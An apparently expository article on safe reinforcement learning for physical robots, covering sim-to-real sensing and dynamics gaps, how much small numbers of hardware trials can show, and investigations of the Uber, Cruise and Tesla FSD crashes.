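A slower robot has more chances to detect someone in plain view. Suppose the lidar scans ten times a second and can detect people within 2 m. At 1.5 m/s, the robot gets about 8 scans before it has to start braking, and at 0.75 m/s it gets about 22. If each scan has an independent 50% chance of detecting a person in dark clothing, the probability of missing that person in all of those scans falls from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 4 million.

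If the coat absorbs the laser in every scan, the extra scans don't help, but halving the speed still cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. The lower speed also makes every trip take twice as long, including the great majority in which nobody is there.

#### Monitoring the sensors

A monitor checks for signs that the sensors have become unreliable, such as too few lidar returns, and slows or stops the robot if it finds any. Scarbro and colleagues suggest using the shield as a warning too, so that the machine hands control to a person or aborts when it reaches a state where the shield allows no action. Engineers can estimate before deployment how often this will happen.

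False alarms from monitoring reduce a robot's working time. If a monitor checks ten scans a second and raises a false alarm on one in a thousand, it stops the robot every 100 seconds on average. If each restart takes 10 seconds, the robot loses about 9% of its working time. A less sensitive monitor would stop the robot less often but miss more real faults. Even a sensitive monitor may detect a dusty lidar but miss a single dark coat, because the few missing returns can look like open floor.

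## Trials on physical robots

A policy can crash more often on a real robot than in simulation while its published safety score barely changes. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies in simulation and tested them in 500 trials on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot (*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*). The share of runs that reached the goal fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the real robot. Collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, or about 40 crashes, and the other 2% of the real runs presumably ran out of time. Yet their safety rate was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the real robot.

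The simulated arena measured 10 by 10 meters and held eight cylinders, four of them placed randomly. The policy's inputs were 20 lidar distances covering 180 degrees, the distance and direction of the goal, its last commands and a running cost budget. Training needed little privileged information beyond the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the simulator used to assign a cost of 1 for each step within 0.5 m and to end the run at 0.4 m. The simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, which is smaller than the Jackal, so both the body and the sensor changed between training and deployment.

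The training limit applied to the worst runs instead of the average run. For a total cost $C$ per run, the conditional value at risk is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{u}\Big\{u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. If nine runs in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is only 1.5, but the CVaR is 15, which exceeds the study's limit of 10. In simulation, the method had fewer collisions than all six alternatives, including one with a lower average cost. On the real robot, the only comparison is an illustrated run in which a baseline policy came within half a meter of an obstacle. The 500 trials therefore don't show whether the CVaR limit made the policy transfer better.

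### Why collisions rose and the safety rate did not

The safety rate is the percentage of recorded states, rather than runs, that count as safe. For each state, a program computes bounds on the speeds and turning rates that the network could output for any observation within 0.01 of the recorded one. It then simulates nine commands within those bounds, each for one control interval. The state counts as safe if none of the commands brings the robot within 0.4 m of an obstacle. The bounds on the network's output are proven, but He and colleagues note that the collision check is not a formal proof that the moving robot is safe.

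Most states in a run that ends in a crash are uneventful. In the real runs that ended in collisions, 91.0% of states still counted as safe, compared with 99.9% in the successful runs. If 8% of all states came from collision runs, the overall rate would be 99.2%, which matches the reported figure. Even if every run had ended in a similar crash, the safety rate would have been 91%.

The check also leaves out some causes of real crashes. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and motor delays, among other difficulties. The check assumes that the robot carries out each command immediately, so a delay has no effect on the score. An obstacle that the lidar misses affects the score only when the robot is within one control interval of hitting it. The safety rate reasonably measures how sensitive a policy is to small input errors, but it can't replace a collision count.

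The trials used real physics and a real lidar, but the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation. There were no moving people, glass doors, tabletops above the lidar's scanning plane or corners that could hide someone. The collision rate could be much higher in a warehouse, and the trials can't be used to estimate how much higher.

The 500 trials may also cover far fewer than 500 different situations. In simulation, each policy drove ten fixed routes. The real collision rate had a standard deviation of 4.0 points across policies, which would result if four of the five policies crashed on 10% of their runs and the fifth never crashed. Repeating the same ten routes in the physical trials could produce that pattern. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the collision rate would run from about 6% to 11%. Repeated routes would make it wider.

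### Penalizing disagreement among simulators

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address the dynamics gap directly. Ordinary domain randomization limits the average cost over many simulators, and the real machine may be worse than that average. They prove that the real cost is at most

$$J_c^{\text{real}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\,(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D\big(T_\xi, T_{\text{real}}\big)(s,a)\right]$$

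Here $\xi$ stands for one simulator's settings, such as mass and friction, $L$ measures how sharply future cost changes with the state, and $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state.

Nobody knows $T_{\text{real}}$ in advance, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among $n$ simulators as a substitute. At each step, it gives all of them the same state and action and adds the variance of their predictions to the cost:

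$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + w \sum_j \text{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose two simulators have floors with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6. If a robot at 2 m/s brakes as hard as it can for 0.1 seconds, one predicts a speed of 1.80 m/s and the other 1.41 m/s, so the penalty is large. If it brakes gently at 0.5 m/s², both predict 1.95 m/s and there is no penalty. The policy therefore learns to brake early and gently.

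This guarantee covers dynamics but not sensing. At the blind corner, every simulator has the hidden person's exact position, so their predictions can all match, which makes the penalty zero. The penalty is also zero for a lidar that misses dark clothing, because the predictions start from the true state. The guarantee holds only if $w$ is large enough. As and colleagues suggest starting with a high value on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit.

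Their hardware trials also kept sensing errors small. They ran five trials per policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten per policy on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Motion capture measured the car's position and orientation, and the goal and obstacles were fixed, so the policy had almost the full state. The Go1's cost counted the steps on which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. The researchers chose this cost because the robot measures its joint angles reliably.

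SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real robots. On the car, they still exceeded it when the training limit was set to zero. On the Go1, every SPiDR trial ended without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier robust method, completed only 12% of its trials. However, RAMU had trained in a single simulator without randomization, which makes the comparison less informative.

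As and colleagues also trained a policy to balance a pole using camera images, calculating the penalty from the exact state. The policy stayed within its penalty limit, but only in simulation, where testing used different dynamics from training and the same camera.

### Two probabilistic guarantees from November 2026

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which provides the method for turning an expected-cost limit into a bound on the probability of harm, also includes trials with a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Its main safety theorem covers the policies produced during training. If the first is safe, then with high probability no later one exceeds the limit by more than a margin that depends on errors in the estimated costs and gradients.

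All training takes place in a simulator, so the theorem doesn't cover differences between simulated and real sensing or dynamics. It can account for sensor noise only as the simulator models it. For transfer to the physical robots, the researchers relied on domain randomization, varying friction, pushes and joint-sensor errors for the humanoid, and thrust, drag and delays for the drone.

The experiments don't meet all the theorem's conditions even in simulation. The required number of runs per update grows with the number of network weights $d$:

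$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2\,d\,B^2 \ln(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $B$ bounds each component of the gradient estimate, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the probability of failure per update. The humanoid's walking network has more than 40,000 weights. With $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, each update would need about 130 million runs. The experiment used 2,048 simulated robots at a time. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

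On hardware, the humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, while policies without a safety constraint broke those limits. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles. During training, the simulator had computed the cost from exact heights and obstacle distances. These demonstrations don't include a collision rate, so they show that the policies can run on real machines but not how often they fail.

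In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) propose testing each new policy before it controls the machine. Their method, Dejavu, uses records from an older policy that is already running safely. It weights each recorded cost by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, relative to the older policy.

Suppose the old policy passes the blind corner at full speed on 20% of runs, and the new one would do so on 40%. If full-speed runs average 0.02 collisions each and slower runs have none, the old policy averages 0.004 collisions per run. Counting its full-speed runs twice gives an estimate of 0.008 for the new policy before it has driven. The method deploys the new policy once an upper confidence bound on this estimate falls below the limit, here 0.01.

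The expected number of recorded runs is at least roughly

$$2\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of a wrong approval, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted cost and $s$ is the distance from the new policy's expected cost to the limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the policy in this example needs about 24,000 runs. A policy that would go at full speed on only 25% of runs needs about 1,500. Small changes are therefore much cheaper to approve than large ones.

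Dejavu needs no bound on the dynamics gap because its records come from the real environment. Its proof assumes that the policy observes the exact state. The same weighting should work with imperfect sensor readings if both policies choose actions from the recorded readings, because the probabilities of the sensor errors then cancel out. But the recorded costs must be correct, because a robot that fails to detect some of its collisions could pass the test while exceeding the limit.

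Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu only in simulation, with a second simulator standing in for the real world. It stayed safe in three tasks, each with 20 training runs. Two of the tasks had a data budget of 10 million steps, which would take one robot about 56 hours to collect at 50 steps per second.

### A quadruped that memorized its obstacles

Privileged information can also reach a deployed policy through its weights. In *PriPG-RL*, Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, with help from a planner that had the positions and sizes of six cylindrical obstacles. The policy received only four numbers, the coordinates of the robot and of the goal, both in training and on the real robot.

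In simulation, Amiri and colleagues' method reached the goal in all the final test runs, compared with 35% for an earlier method that also learns from a planner. On the real Go2 robot, ten motion-capture cameras, accurate to 0.02 mm, supplied the robot's position. They show the robot crossing the course without a collision but don't give a number of trials or a success rate.

The obstacles were cylinders that never moved, so the robot could learn where not to walk without detecting them. The clear gaps between neighboring cylinders were about a meter wide. If someone moved a cylinder into one of these gaps, the robot would walk toward it as before. Amiri and colleagues call the problem partially observable because the obstacles are missing from the policy's inputs, but in a fixed layout the robot's position determines where the obstacles are relative to it. The trial shows that a planner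 can make learning easier, but it is weak evidence that the robot could handle hazards in unknown places.

### Failures that trace back to the sensor

In *REASAN*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a Go2 using only onboard sensors and an onboard computer, with a lidar mounted above the head. One network turns the last 15 lidar scans into 180 distances around the robot. A navigation policy computes a velocity from these distances, a second policy adjusts it to avoid collisions, and a third moves the legs.

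Training was easier because the simulator provided information that was unavailable on the real robot. It gave the navigation and avoidance policies nearly exact distances, with a little random noise. It also used the obstacles' true velocities to calculate rewards, and a complete map to reward the robot for following a good route.

The robot crossed a 40 m² test area ten times, apparently in each of three scenes: one with static obstacles, one with a person who stepped into its path and one with a dead end. In a fourth test, a person herded it back and forth for five rounds. Two robots also walked near each other for 93 seconds. The speed limit was 2 m/s in all of these tests, and there were no collisions. About 20% of runs failed in the densest simulated scene with scattered obstacles, so the real scenes were probably easier.

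Yuan and colleagues then found two situations in which the robot failed:

- It avoided obstacles as low as 0.34 m but not one of 0.3 m, which the lidar could not detect from its position above the head. The smallest obstacles in training measured 0.5 m. More training with low obstacles would not make this one visible, so the researchers suggest a second lidar closer to the ground.
- It fell over when a small box on a long rod approached quickly from behind and above. The simulator contained no small overhanging obstacles, and the lidar is poor at capturing fast motion. The 180 distances also describe horizontal directions only, so they can't properly represent an object above the robot. Fixing this would probably take new training cases and a different input format.

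A safety filter that used the same lidar would have missed the low obstacle too.

### Depth cameras and hidden surfaces

Depth cameras also have a narrow field of view. Yuan and colleagues point out that Agile But Safe, a 2024 system for fast quadrupeds, relies on a depth camera and so can't detect obstacles in every direction or work reliably in low light. It mainly handles obstacles directly in the robot's path. A person approaching from outside the camera's view may appear too late for the robot to stop.

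In *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance*, Ikeshima, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Franka Research 3 arm with seven joints. Its inputs include the distance from the hand to the nearest obstacle and the direction away from that obstacle. The simulator calculates both from exact geometry. On the real arm, software estimates them from a color and depth camera, whose view the arm itself can block. The real arm avoided moving obstacles, although training had included only stationary ones.

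The estimate can only use surfaces that the camera has captured. If the arm hides a person's hand 15 cm away and the nearest visible surface is 60 cm away, the policy may receive a distance of 60 cm. Training with exact distances doesn't teach it to allow for this error. The inputs don't include the obstacle's velocity, so the policy can't distinguish a hand moving closer from one moving away at the same distance. Ikeshima and colleagues have one version that measures distances only at the robot's hand, which may miss an obstacle near the elbow, and another that measures them along the whole arm.

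The reward is also weak on safety. In its simplest form, it is

$$R = -\lambda\, d_{\text{goal}}$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from the hand to the goal, and $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 2 during a collision. At 50 cm from the goal, each step in collision costs an extra 0.5, but at 1 cm it costs only 0.01. A policy that pressed against an obstacle right next to its goal would lose almost nothing, and better sensing would not change that.

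### What a small number of trials can show

If a robot collides on a fraction $p$ of runs, independently, the probability of $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest collision rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
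| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

If REASAN's ten crossings in each of three scenes count as 30 independent runs, the absence of collisions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 9.5%. That range includes the Jackal's 8%, so we can't conclude that the quadruped is safer than the wheeled robot. To support a limit of 0.01 collisions per run at the same confidence, a robot needs 299 runs without a collision, or 473 runs if one ends in a collision.

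Ten trials per method are enough to distinguish a method that falls in most of its trials from one that falls in none. A safety measure summed over every step, such as SPiDR's count of extreme joint angles, also gives more information per run than a record of rare crashes. But even 500 runs without a failure would be evidence of safety only under the conditions tested. If nobody in the trials wore dark clothing, for example, the results would not show how safely the robot behaves around people who do.

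### Separating sensing errors from dynamics errors

Few hardware studies vary the sensors while keeping everything else the same, so researchers can seldom tell how many failures come from sensing and how many from dynamics. In the Jackal trials, the robot's body, lidar and delays all differed from the simulation. SPiDR's car and PriPG-RL's quadruped used motion capture, so those trials can't measure the effect of sensing errors. REASAN's two failures are exceptions because their causes were easy to identify.

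In simulation, Yuan and colleagues varied only the sensing software. They had trained their distance-estimating network with a larger penalty for overestimates than for underestimates, because overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous. When they removed the extra penalty and left the policies unchanged, the success rate in a test with moving obstacles fell from 65.8% to 27.9%. Errors in the estimated distances must have caused the drop.

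A similar test on hardware would run one policy on the same robot under two conditions, with inputs calculated from motion capture in one and from the robot's own sensors in the other. If collisions rose from 2% to 8%, sensing would account for the extra six percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 200 runs per condition, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

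*Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that estimated its position and velocity from an onboard camera and an inertial unit. The researchers flew Swift on the real track while motion capture recorded its true motion. They measured sensing errors by comparing the onboard estimates with the recording, and dynamics errors by comparing the simulator's predictions with the recording. They modeled each kind of error separately, added both models to the simulator and continued training there. The policy could thus practice with errors like those of its own camera instead of generic noise.

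Swift, an autonomous racing drone, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers corrected for errors they had measured with a particular drone, track and lighting, but this correction couldn't add information missing from the policy's inputs. The inputs described the drone's motion, its last action and the next gate, but not the opponent. Four of Swift's ten losses came from colliding with the opponent's drone and four from hitting a gate.

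## Records from systems in use

Machines in public use meet hazards that the designers of laboratory trials did not think to include. After a serious crash, investigators can often recover what each sensor recorded and how the software used it. The most detailed records come from cars. For most of these vehicles, there is no public evidence that the driving policy was trained with reinforcement learning, so the records are evidence about incomplete sensing and not about the learning method.

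In each crash, either a sensor failed to detect an object or the software misinterpreted the sensor's data. An extra sensor could help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry and lit, and the car's lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras had no reported failures.

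Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The software never labeled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
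| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so after most changes it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted her path as if she were traveling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. The car's sensors had supplied more than five seconds of history, but the software behaved much like a policy that reacts only to its latest observation.

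The car had enough time to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a stop from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, and the car was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact.

The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that situation it was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually instead of braking hard.

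The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had started braking that hard 0.2 seconds after recognizing the danger, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The cameras were the only weak sensors in this case. In the forward camera's recording, the woman appears only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. Radar and lidar, which don't depend on street lighting, detected her earlier.

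Neither the human operator nor Volvo's emergency braking served as a backup. The operator was looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

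On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's findings with a California regulator. Koopman (2024) used those findings and a law firm's investigation to build a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

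The car's lidar had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the car hit her, and the software had labeled her correctly. Both she and the Nissan were in view. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, but the software checked only for conflicts with the car's own path and didn't consider what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the self-driving car did. About a second later, the self-driving car's software lost track of her, and afterward it identified her only intermittently. She landed in the self-driving car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking could have prevented contact only if the car had sent the command by then. The car sent it 0.53 seconds later, after covering about two-thirds of the distance to her, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

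The car's response to the collision involved both kinds of failure. Near the moment of impact, the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidars, so the software estimated her position inaccurately and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car paused for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on.

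Other sensors did register her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion, so the wheel-speed sensors showed one wheel turning at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car's movement and stopped the car, without inferring that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that without this stop the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

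Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. According to a Cruise summary of the findings, the car was already in the outermost lane but its map did not show this, which contributed to the maneuver.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Koopman objects that the car had time to avoid her, and that it had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. These conclusions are compatible, because human reaction times are longer than 0.78 seconds. But they set different standards, and Koopman's is more relevant to a company that promotes its cars' fast reactions. There is little dispute about the dragging, since Exponent agreed that an attentive driver would not have continued without investigating.

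Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, meaning the components worked as designed. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recorded that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise's engineers could program the right response to that situation only after it had happened.

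### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added software to detect when the cameras were no longer working well enough, so that the car could warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), glare or airborne dust degraded the cameras' performance in the crashes under review, and the monitoring software either failed to recognize this or issued no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track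 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The published findings don't show whether the vehicle ahead was missing from the images or the software overlooked it. If glare had saturated the image, no software could have found the vehicle, and another kind of sensor or a lower speed would have been necessary. If some trace of the vehicle remained, better software might have been enough. The monitor's failure is easier to attribute to software, because recognizing a washed-out image doesn't require seeing what is behind the glare.

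Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing raw camera data that it says eliminates the degradation from glare. Even if this works, it can't recover light that dense fog or dust has blocked.

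In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) estimated that the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The analysis was still open on July 2, when the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by August 12.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests much of the information needed to measure the sensing gap. Tesla must give the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It must also list any reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize, and report how often its monitoring software missed a degraded image or raised a false alarm. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

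In the letter, NHTSA also asks about attempts to reduce unnecessary alarms and braking. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and wants details of any updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. Uber's one-second delay had a similar purpose. Reducing false alarms may prevent rear-end crashes, but it risks a slower response to a real hazard.

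### Crash records and the missing denominator

A single well-documented crash can prove that a failure is possible with real sensors on a real street. No simulator can do that, because its designer decides which failures it contains. Estimating how often the failure occurs also requires a measure of exposure, such as the distance driven in similar conditions.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate from the nine crashes, because that requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. Nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be about one per million miles, while nine in a billion would be a hundredth of that rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not be enough to calculate the rate.

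The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labeling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November 2026, describes three fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly active. That a system was active doesn't establish that it caused the crash, still less that a sensor missed something. Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn from the federal records.

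When events are rare, their rate is highly uncertain even if the distance driven is known. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If injuries occur independently, one injury in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles.

Near misses would provide more data, but most leave no public record. NHTSA investigated Cruise over two reported crashes involving pedestrians and also found two public reports of its cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The encroachments became known because somebody saw and reported them. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. It isn't clear from the published reports how often the software kept changing a pedestrian's label on those trips without consequences. If it had happened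 often, a search of the logs could have exposed the problem before anyone died.

Records also can't show directly what another controller would have done, so investigators use simulation. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking in 20 variations of the Tempe crash. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it left out sensing errors.

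Uber ran newer software on the sensor data recorded in the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Because the readings were real, this is stronger evidence that the original sensors had supplied enough information than it is about how the rest of the encounter would have gone. Once the car brakes, it is no longer where the recorded car was, so its sensors would return different readings. Uber's engineers also knew about this crash when they wrote the new software.

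### Reinforcement learning on balloons and a tokamak

Two well-known physical systems used reinforcement learning with limited sensing. Both are several years old, and neither relied on the policy to avoid people.

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, supplied internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no propellers for steering, so each one moved up or down to find a wind that would keep it within 50 km of a ground station. It could measure the wind only at its own altitude.

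In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) estimated the winds that the balloons' sensors didn't measure. A statistical model combined weather forecasts with the balloons' own measurements. It gave the policy an estimated wind and its uncertainty at each altitude, which together summarized a belief about the wind. The researchers trained the policy on historical weather with random variations added, so that it couldn't rely on the forecasts being right.

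In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with the learned policy were in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous controller. This is good evidence that a policy can cope with large gaps in its observations when its inputs show where they are. It is weaker evidence about preventing harm, because a balloon that drifts away usually just interrupts service. Separate safety rules could override the policy, for example when the battery was low or the pressure in the balloon was too high. After Alphabet closed Loon in 2021, Google researchers released the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator based on this work that includes such rules.

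The second system was TCV, an experimental fusion reactor in Lausanne, Switzerland. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic coils hold a hot plasma away from the walls. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) gave their policy 92 measurements of magnetic fields and coil currents, which it used to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

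During training, a simulator calculated the plasma's exact shape and position, which were used to compute the reward. The deployed policy had only the sensor measurements. The actor had to run very fast, so it was a small network without memory, while the critic was larger and had memory. The policy worked on the real machine, probably because the magnetic measurements nearly determine the plasma's shape. The researchers had also simulated sensor noise and power-supply delays, and had varied the plasma properties they could not measure well.

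In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and the policy took over at a preset time. Each run lasted only a few seconds, and a loss of control would normally end it without endangering anyone. The plasma in a power-producing reactor would hold much more energy, so a similar failure could damage the machine.

Later work addressed errors that persist instead of averaging out, a problem that also affects cars and robots. In *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Tracey and colleagues (2023) gave the policy a running total of its past error, a simple form of memory. This substantially reduced the long-term error in the plasma current. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) used a policy to limit harm on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The policy adjusted the heating and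 the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk of an instability below a threshold. A learned model of the machine's measurements predicted that risk, so the protection depended on the model's accuracy.
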